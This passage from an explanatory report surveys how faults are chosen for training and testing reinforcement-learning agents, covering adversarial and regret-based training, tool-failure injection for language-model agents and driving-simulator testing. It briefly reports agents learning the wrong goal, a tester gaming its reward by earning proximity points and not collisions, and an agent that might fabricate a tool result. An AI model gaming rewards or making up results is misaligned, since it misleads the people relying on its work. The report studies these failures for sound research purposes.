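The inner part of the formula finds the disturbance that hurts a given policy most, and the outer part finds the policy that does best under its own worst disturbance. The formula does not include probability, so a rare fault counts as much as a common one. In practice, the computer trains the agent's policy and the adversary's together and may not find the true worst case.

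An agent trained against a learned adversary can overfit to it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. If the adversary then switches to wind from the south, the robot may learn to lean south and forget what it learned before. The robot and the adversary can repeat this cycle without the robot ever becoming robust.

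The researchers found the same weakness in a simulated robot. Agents did well against the adversary they had trained with but much worse against adversaries from other training runs. The researchers then trained each agent with three adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. These agents did much better against unfamiliar adversaries.

The next test was on robots with altered friction. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

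| Robot | No disturbance | Randomized friction and mass | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots. It had an advantage because the test used friction values from its training range, while the adversaries had only interfered with the robots' movements. But on the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, randomization did worse than training without disturbances. The agent had learned to run well only at low friction. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 times normal to 0.5–1.5 times normal, an adjustment the adversaries did not need, randomization became the most robust method for this robot too.

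### Impossible tasks

An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails will learn to create impossible tasks if it can, because its reward does not require the tasks to be solvable.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, tested a learned adversary and domain randomization in a small game called Lava World. The agent stands on a platform surrounded by lava and searches for a goal it can't see. It loses 1 point for every step, up to 20 steps, and stepping into the lava loses it 15 points and ends the game. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. Searching the platform would then lose the agent 20 points, so it learned to jump straight into the lava. The agent also learned to do this under domain randomization, because most of the possible goals were in the lava.

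A better objective for the adversary is regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own:

regret(π, *f*) = max over π′ of *R*(π′, *f*) − *R*(π, *f*).

If every policy crashes in condition *f*, the best return is also low, so the adversary gains little by choosing *f*. It gains more from a condition that the agent fails but another policy could handle. The agent tries to minimize its largest regret. Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 as a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a program designs the agent's training environments. If neither side can improve, and any success earns at least as much as any failure, the agent can solve every solvable environment.

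Lava World shows why this condition matters. When the goal is in the lava, an agent loses about 15 points by jumping immediately and 20 by searching fully, so an agent that searches still has some regret. The regret adversary therefore kept some of its goals in the lava. The trained agent's worst result on reachable goals was not as good as it could have been.

Lanier and colleagues proposed FARR, which explicitly excludes impossible tasks. Engineers choose a threshold λ, the lowest return they would expect an ideal agent to get in service. A condition is feasible if some policy can reach λ in it. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible condition and is otherwise trained to minimize the agent's return. With λ = −10 in Lava World, every goal in the lava was infeasible, and FARR produced the best worst-case result on the remaining goals. It also did well with three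 simulated robots that the adversary pushed, although domain randomization and regret-based training were sometimes adequate when the threshold left only the easier conditions.

FARR applies the Apollo supervisors' rule that there must be a way out, but it identifies hopeless cases automatically, by training a separate agent on each condition and checking whether that agent reaches λ. This takes a lot of computation, and if the separate agent misses a difficult solution, FARR will wrongly treat a survivable fault as hopeless. It also found new conditions by trying a few at a time at random, which would work poorly if there were many kinds of fault.

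### How to estimate regret

Regret depends on the best achievable return, which engineers rarely know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. A third program learns to design environments where this difference is large. If both agents fail in an environment, the estimated regret is zero, even if a better agent could have succeeded. The designer is also difficult to train. It makes many decisions before it gets any reward, and it tends to produce environments that are too similar to one another.

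Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates environments at random instead of using a learned designer. It estimates the agent's regret in each environment and keeps those with the highest estimates for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the environments it has kept, such as adding a wall to a maze, and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high. Over many rounds, these changes can build up difficult cases that random generation would seldom produce.

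PLR and ACCEL commonly estimate regret in one of two ways. One takes the agent's best past return in that environment and subtracts the return it can expect now. The other measures how much better the episode went than the agent had predicted. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that both estimates tend to be low for the hardest environments. The agent has no past success in those environments, and its episodes there usually go worse than predicted.

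Some researchers have replaced regret with learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate in an environment. The score is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest if it succeeds half the time, so it favors environments the agent has begun to learn but not mastered. But if chance alone fixes the agent's success rate in an environment at 50%, the score stays at its maximum however long the agent practices.

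Mead and colleagues estimate regret from the agent's own predictions during an episode. Suppose a drone's predicted return rises to 80 and the flight ends with a return of 20. If the prediction was accurate, a better policy could have achieved at least 80, so the regret is at least 60. The full method averages such gaps over the episode. Because an agent may be too optimistic about an impossible task, the researchers set the score to zero for any environment the agent has never solved. The drawback is that a hard but survivable fault gets no priority until the agent has survived it once.

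They tested the estimate in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the way and the agent had to find a key. Such mazes were a small share of those generated at random. PLR did very badly with the older estimates but was the best of the existing methods with the new one. The researchers also built DEGen, a learned designer that creates each part of the maze as it comes into the agent's view, so that the designer gets feedback sooner. DEGen did better still, and its lead widened when the mazes grew from 13 to 21 squares across. But it took about four times as long to train, and in ordinary mazes without keys it was only about as good as PLR and ACCEL.

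*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also improved the estimate, by adding a measure of how badly a model predicts what will happen next in an environment. It gave priority, too, to environments that seemed to help the agent in other environments. After the same number of training updates, its agents' average success rate in unfamiliar mazes was 22 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of agents trained with ACCEL, and training took 6 percent longer.

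Domain randomization takes much less time per update, so a fair comparison should also consider total training time. In these mazes, 20,000 updates with randomization took 12.4 hours and 10,000 with TRACED took 13.8, and TRACED still solved more mazes. But when Cho and colleagues continued single runs of TRACED and ACCEL to 45,000 updates, performance rose at first and then fluctuated. They reported TRACED's results at 10,000 updates partly to avoid this instability.

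Random selection may also be better early in training. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent at first has high regret almost everywhere, so regret estimates hardly help to choose between environments. Their method, PATH, starts with easy environments and follows random sequences of harder ones to cover as wide a range as possible. Once random choices mostly lead to environments like those already covered, it switches to environments where the estimated regret is still high. They report that PATH outperformed randomization, PLR and ACCEL in mazes and a simulated walking task.

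### When an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent that has rarely met a certain situation may still act competently in it but pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse could earn almost as much reward by learning to go to the corner as to the cheese. Similarly, an autopilot that trains mostly with working sensors might learn to keep the airspeed indicator at a certain number, which is the wrong goal when the indicator fails.

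In theory, minimizing the largest regret prevents this. If an agent's regret is at most ε in every environment, its average regret is also at most ε, however common each environment is in service. This holds for agents that can tell which environment they are in, and a slightly weaker version holds for those that can't.

The researchers tested the theory in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of revealing mazes, where the right and wrong goals led to different behavior, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With domain randomization, the agent needed about 10 percent of the mazes to be revealing to reliably learn the right goal in two of the kinds, and about 1 percent in the third. In the corner maze, all the regret methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most robust method was a version of ACCEL that used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible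 return in each maze. It did well in all three kinds even at the lowest share, but engineers seldom have such an algorithm for a real task.

With an ordinary estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain randomization in the most complex maze, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. In the revealing mazes, chests were scarce and the mouse hardly ever got a high return by chance. The best return so far was therefore a poor estimate of the best possible return, so ACCEL concentrated on the wrong mazes.

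The regret methods also need a source of revealing mazes. PLR could only replay mazes that random generation had produced. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one, but when the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL could succeed even if random generation never produced a revealing maze. All the methods assume that the reward is correct in the rare situations. An agent that earns points for a steady airspeed reading will learn to keep the reading steady even when the indicator is faulty, and more practice will not correct this.

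### Environments written by a language model

ACCEL makes small changes without regard to what they mean. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) instead had a language model write training environments as programs. Their method, DiCode, gives the model a description of an earlier environment and the agent's success rates, and prompts it to write a suitable next one. The agent was learning Craftax, a survival game in which it has to gather materials, make equipment and fight. In one environment, the model supplied extra materials and a workstation for making iron armor. Once the agent could make the armor, the model removed this help.

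After two billion steps of training, DiCode's agents scored an average of 48.55 in unfamiliar worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They made iron armor in 47 percent of episodes, against 15 percent, and defeated one late-game opponent in 15 percent, which agents trained by the other methods never did. The gain depended on the language model both following the agent's progress and changing the practice environment. When the researchers withheld the agent's results and the earlier environment from the model, the score fell to 41.12. When the model could set goals but not change the environment, the score fell to 42.82.

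The best alternative was an agent that had played the normal game in a new random world each time. It did at least as well as PLR and a method based on learnability. In Craftax, those two methods could choose only the terrain layout, which may have limited their effect.

DiCode's environments taught skills and did not simulate broken equipment, so the experiment is indirect evidence for failure injection. But Mitsides and colleagues show that a computer can write new scripts during training and adjust them to the trainee, much as an instructor would between sessions.

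### Tool failures in the training of language-model agents

Language models increasingly act as agents, calling tools such as search engines and databases that sometimes fail. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected such failures at random during reinforcement learning. With a set probability, they replaced a tool's result with a message that the tool was unavailable. When up to 5 percent of calls failed in training, a small model of about 3 billion parameters did almost as well in later tests as it did without injected failures. It did noticeably worse when the training failure rate was high.

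According to the researchers, the agent then completed too few tasks to earn the rewards it learns from. Failures add up quickly over a long task. If a task needs ten calls and each fails 5 percent of the time, about 60 percent of attempts have no failed calls. If each fails 30 percent of the time, only about 3 percent do. The experiment shows how many random failures training can tolerate, but not that practicing with them made the agent better at recovering.

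Real tools also fail in more than one way. For *Agent-Reflex* (2026), researchers ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families by form, then injected errors from all eight at random during training. They balanced the families instead of matching their frequencies in the records, so that the agent would see enough of the rare ones to learn how to recover. Like the designers of evidence-based training, the researchers used past failures to decide what to practice and grouped them so that every kind would come up.

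*SENTINEL* (2026) describes another method, which looks for specific weaknesses in an agent's failed runs and generates new training tasks to target them. The tasks can change as the agent improves, but a fault that never came up in its runs will not lead to a new task.

Impossible tasks are a problem here too. *Bench2Robust* (2026) criticizes PALADIN, an earlier method that trains agents on examples of recovery from injected failures, for not controlling whether the task can still be solved. If the only tool that could provide an answer is broken, the agent should report this. An agent rewarded only for finishing the task might instead learn to keep calling the tool or to make up a result.

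Failures without an error message are harder to train for. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents by injecting four faults, each at a chosen step: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a result with a wrong value in the right format. The first three produce an error that the agent only has to read. The wrong value looks like any other result, and earlier studies had found that models tend to trust such values. An agent trained only with "not available" messages would get no practice at noticing wrong values.

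## One set of faults chosen in three ways

Scripts, random sampling and learned adversaries are easiest to compare when they choose from the same faults. In the following example, an agent lands an uncrewed spacecraft in a simulator that can produce 200 faults, one per run. All the figures are invented. In one fault, the altimeter freezes at the last height it measured. This happens in 1 of 100,000 real descents, and the agent crashes 30 percent of the time when it does. For now, suppose that the agent handles everything else perfectly.

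### How many runs it takes to see a crash

If the computer draws faults as often as they occur in service, the chance of a crash in any one run is

1/100,000 × 0.3 = 0.000003,

or one crash per 333,000 runs on average. If it picks each of the 200 faults equally often, the chance is 1/200 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or one crash per 667 runs. An instructor who scripts the altimeter fault every time will see a crash in about three runs out of ten.

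| How the fault is chosen | Chance of a crash per run | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| As often as in service | 3 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| Each of 200 faults equally often | 1.5 in 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| The altimeter fault every time | 3 in 10 | 9 |

Even scripted runs can miss the weakness. If the runs are independent, the chance that the agent survives all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But if the agent crashes only in certain winds and the script always uses the same wind, the instructor learns little more from ten runs than from one, and so should vary the details.

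The script does so well here because the instructor already suspects the altimeter. An instructor who did not know where the weakness lay would have to script all 200 faults. Running each fault ten times would take 2,000 runs and leave a 3 percent chance of missing the weakness, only slightly lower than the 5 percent chance with 2,000 runs of equal random sampling.

A learned adversary also starts without this knowledge. Unless it has some evidence to learn from, such as near misses or the failures of a weaker agent, it will do little better than random selection until the first crash. After that, it can keep choosing the altimeter fault.

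### From a crash rate to a risk

A fault's danger in service depends on both how often it occurs and how often it leads to a crash. The agent crashed in 30 percent of scripted runs with the altimeter fault, but that fault occurs in only 1 of 100,000 descents, so it causes 0.3 × 1/100,000, or three crashes per million descents. Suppose a second fault occurs in 1 of 100 descents and the agent crashes in 1 percent of those. The second fault would cause 100 crashes per million descents, about 33 times as many as the altimeter fault, even though its crash rate in scripted tests would be 30 times lower.

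Uesato and colleagues use a general form of this correction. They weight each failure by the natural probability of its starting conditions, divided by the probability that the tester would choose them. With equal sampling, the weight for the altimeter fault is (1/100,000) ÷ (1/200), or 0.002. In 20,000 runs, about 100 would include the fault and 30 would end in a crash. The estimated risk is then 30 × 0.002 ÷ 20,000, which is again three in a million.

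The correction works only if the tester has some chance of choosing every condition in which the agent can fail. It also requires the natural frequency of each fault, which may be little more than a guess for rare faults. If the assumed frequency of the altimeter fault is ten times too low, the estimated risk will also be ten times too low.

Testing at the natural rate avoids this problem but takes far longer. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its cars for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that they were safe enough to deploy.

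### What an adversary would pick

Now suppose the agent has trouble with three of the faults. A safe landing earns 1 point and a crash earns 0. Regret is again the best achievable average score minus the agent's average score.

| Fault | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only engine stops close to the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The altimeter freezes | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
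| A small thruster sticks | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An adversary that minimizes the agent's score will stop the engine every time. No policy can land after that, so the agent learns nothing useful. It may even learn to give up when it could succeed, as Lanier and colleagues found in Lava World. An adversary that maximizes regret will freeze the altimeter. The regret shrinks as the agent improves. Once the agent crashes in fewer than 1 percent of runs with a frozen altimeter, the adversary will switch to the thruster. Random selection would keep using all three faults. Mitsides and colleagues describe random selection as a special case of the same game, in which the program that picks the tasks gets the same reward whatever it picks.

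The Apollo supervisors' rule that there must be a way out would also have excluded the engine failure. It would not have helped them choose between the altimeter and the thruster, a kind of choice they based on what they knew about the team. Regret provides a single number for making both decisions, although it is this easy to calculate only in an invented example.

The adversary's choice also depends on the scoring. If the designers gave 0.4 points for a crash that spared the scientific instruments, and the agent never managed this after an engine failure, the regret for the engine failure would rise to 0.4 and the adversary would choose it over the altimeter failure. The designers may want this, since limiting the damage is a useful skill. A supervisor who applied the way-out rule strictly would leave out the engine failure.

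### Checking for a way out by computer

Researchers who test self-driving cars have automated the supervisors' rule in several ways. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeds in the same situation. This check is simple and cautious, but it excludes any survivable situation in which both agents fail.

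*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates whether the hardest possible braking and steering could still prevent a collision. This calculation doesn't depend on another agent's skill. But it assumes that vehicles react instantly, so it may accept some situations in which a real car couldn't avoid a collision.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans both an attack by another vehicle and the tested car's escape. The program first plans the attack, such as cutting in too close, while assuming that the tested car drives on without reacting. It then keeps the attack fixed and plans the car's response, which may begin only after the attack has started. When the program planned both together, the requirement to keep the tested car safe could push the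 attacker away and cancel the attack. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that the data could represent.

### A fault missing from the simulator

Suppose the engine's exhaust kicks up dust near the ground, which makes the altimeter readings drift. This happens in 1 of 20,000 real descents, and the agent crashes every time. Because the simulator doesn't model dust, random sampling, an instructor and an adversary would all miss this fault, however many runs they had. It would cause 50 crashes per million real descents, almost 17 times as many as the frozen altimeter, but no estimate from the simulator would include them.

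Lanier and colleagues point out that training an agent against an adversary guarantees its worst-case performance only for the variations the adversary can produce. Similarly, a simulator without the radar's circuits could not have produced Apollo 11's radar fault.

Designers can sometimes prepare an agent for an unknown cause by simulating its symptom. Practice with a frozen altimeter would help if the dust froze the altimeter, but the dust makes the reading drift. An agent that has learned to spot a reading that never changes may trust one that changes slowly.

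### Direct comparisons in driving simulators

Researchers have compared hand-written rules, random selection and learned adversaries in driving simulators. These tests mostly vary the behavior of other road users, such as a car that cuts in, rather than breaking parts of the tested car. They show how well each method finds hard situations, but they are indirect evidence about equipment failures.

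In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) set up eight common situations that lead to crashes, each on ten routes, and used four programs to generate scenarios for them. Ruan and colleagues later ran the same four programs alongside newer ones, including their own.

| Program | How it chooses | Collision rate in 2022 | Collision rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | Learned adversary | 49% | 58% |
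| AdvSim | Search over other vehicles' paths | 62% | 59% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | Hand-written rules | 67% | 68% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Search within hand-written limits | 73% | 63% |
| ChatScene | Scenarios written as code | not tested | 83% |
| ScenePilot | Learned adversary with a feasibility check | not tested | 89% |

The hand-written rules caused more collisions than the older learned adversary in both comparisons. Their scenarios also worked best against other agents. In 2022, 86 percent of these scenarios made at least two of four test agents crash, compared with 60 percent for Learning-to-Collide. ScenePilot shows that a learned adversary can now do much better than the hand-written rules.

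The collision rates were high largely because the tested agents drove poorly. The three in the 2026 comparison received only four numbers as input, one of which indicated whether a vehicle was ahead. In a separate test with left turns across traffic, Ruan and colleagues generated scenarios against the simulator's own autopilot. The autopilot crashed in 11 percent of them and two more capable driving systems in 15 and 16 percent. The three simple agents crashed in 57 to 88 percent.

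Neither comparison included random selection, which other studies show can be hard to beat. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an experiment in which a learned tester had clearly beaten a random one. Both testers controlled the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather. The published code's default setting missed many of the random tester's collisions. When they counted collisions fairly, the learned tester found 6.15 violations on a straight route and the random one found 6.20. Results on two other routes were also about equal.

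The learned tester had stored what it learned in a table with a row for each exact situation, described by 19 values. It almost never met the same situation twice, so it could rarely use what it had stored. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and had the tester aim only for collisions with the vehicle in front. The new tester found about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes but fewer on the third, where it had learned to steer toward the tested car without hitting it. Its reward formula gave points at every step for getting close, and the tester collected those instead of the much larger reward for a rare collision.

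Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five methods that guide the search for failures. Each method had 12 hours per task. In a simple task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, random testing found 5,731 distinct crashes and the best guided method, MDPFuzz, found 5,861. With a walking robot, the figures were 8,026 and 11,945. In a driving simulator, they were 157 and 291. Random testing fell to fourth place there, although MDPFuzz's results varied widely between repetitions.

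Random testing did well on the easier tasks partly because it needed no time to choose each test. On the hill-climbing task, it completed 626,885 tests, about seven times as many as one of the more elaborate methods. It also did well because the agents failed often, in 1 to 7 percent of random tests. If the hill-climbing agent had failed as rarely as the landing agent, three times in a million runs, the same number of random tests would have found about two failures.

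A count of crashes can also be misleading. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in the driving simulator, but they fell into only two groups of similar behavior, while those from random testing fell into about six. The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions, which is a good reason to use more than one.

### Which scenarios make better drivers

A method that finds many failures does not necessarily provide good practice. In *CAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of driving agent in four ways on 400 traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and tested it on another 100. The adversarial tests changed another vehicle's path to cause a collision.

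| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic | Share of route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial attacks fixed before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Adversarial attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Adversarial attacks helped much more when the program kept adapting them to the agent. The hand-written rules came close to the adaptive adversary on crashes in adversarial traffic, and the small difference could be chance. But the rules made the agent too cautious, so it completed less of its route. The adaptive method also had an advantage in the adversarial tests because the program that adapted the attacks also generated those tests. That advantage does not explain the method's better results in recorded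 traffic.

Further training on ScenePilot's scenarios reduced an agent's collision rate from 85 percent to 7 percent on routes it had not practiced, while training on ChatScene's reduced it to 13 percent. But ChatScene's scenarios worked better for the two situations that involved obstacles.

The response an agent learns can matter more than how a program chose the problem. Zeng and colleagues trained a driving system to imitate responses that their program had generated. How much the system improved depended on how much time the response left between the car and the vehicle ahead, not on which generator produced the scenarios. An instructor who sets a good problem but teaches a poor response would have a similar difficulty.

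### Why crews and agents need different practice

These results don't apply directly to pilots, because pilots get so little practice. Evidence-based training requires four faults a year, so a pilot would need 50 years to meet 200 different ones. The landing agent could practice each of its 200 faults about 1,500 times in 300,000 episodes, roughly the number the DeepMind humanoid had. Engineers can therefore accept many episodes with unhelpful faults, but an airline needs someone to choose faults carefully.

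However, the computer has to choose quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier program took about 153 seconds to create one adversarial scene, so a million scenes would take one machine almost five years. Their own program took about 3.3 seconds per scene during training, faster than anyone could write individual scripts, and would create a million scenes in 39 days.

People can learn from a single failure because someone can explain it to them. After the mistaken abort in July 1969, one debriefing and a handwritten list changed how the controllers responded to alarms. A reinforcement-learning agent receives only a reward, which the training program uses to make small changes to the numbers, or weights, in its neural network. The agent may therefore need to encounter the same fault hundreds of times. Engineers can study the failure, but they have to turn what they learn into new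 code, a different reward or more practice.

Once an agent has learned a response, engineers can copy its weights into every vehicle. An airline has to train each pilot separately, and pilots forget. But copying also spreads any remaining weakness, so if one vehicle can't handle a fault, the others may not be able to either. Pilots differ, and one crew member may notice what another has missed.

Pilots also bring general knowledge to the simulator. Half an hour of varied practice was enough for most of one group of experienced pilots to handle a new combination of faults, but they already knew how aircraft fly. An agent trained only on the landing task learns about altimeters only from its episodes, so its training has to vary many things that no instructor would think of teaching a pilot. Agents built on language models fall in between, since they have broad knowledge and can follow a written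 procedure without further training.

The calculation for ten scripted runs is also valid only if the agent's weights stay the same. A crew that crashes because of a frozen altimeter will watch the altimeter on the next run. Ten runs with one crew would mostly measure how quickly it learns, so an examiner would need ten crews who didn't know about the fault in advance.

Practice can give crews and agents a false idea of how common a fault is. If the altimeter froze in every practice descent, an agent might learn to ignore it even when it worked. An instructor can tell a crew that the fault is rare, but engineers have to teach an agent this by including enough ordinary descents in its training.
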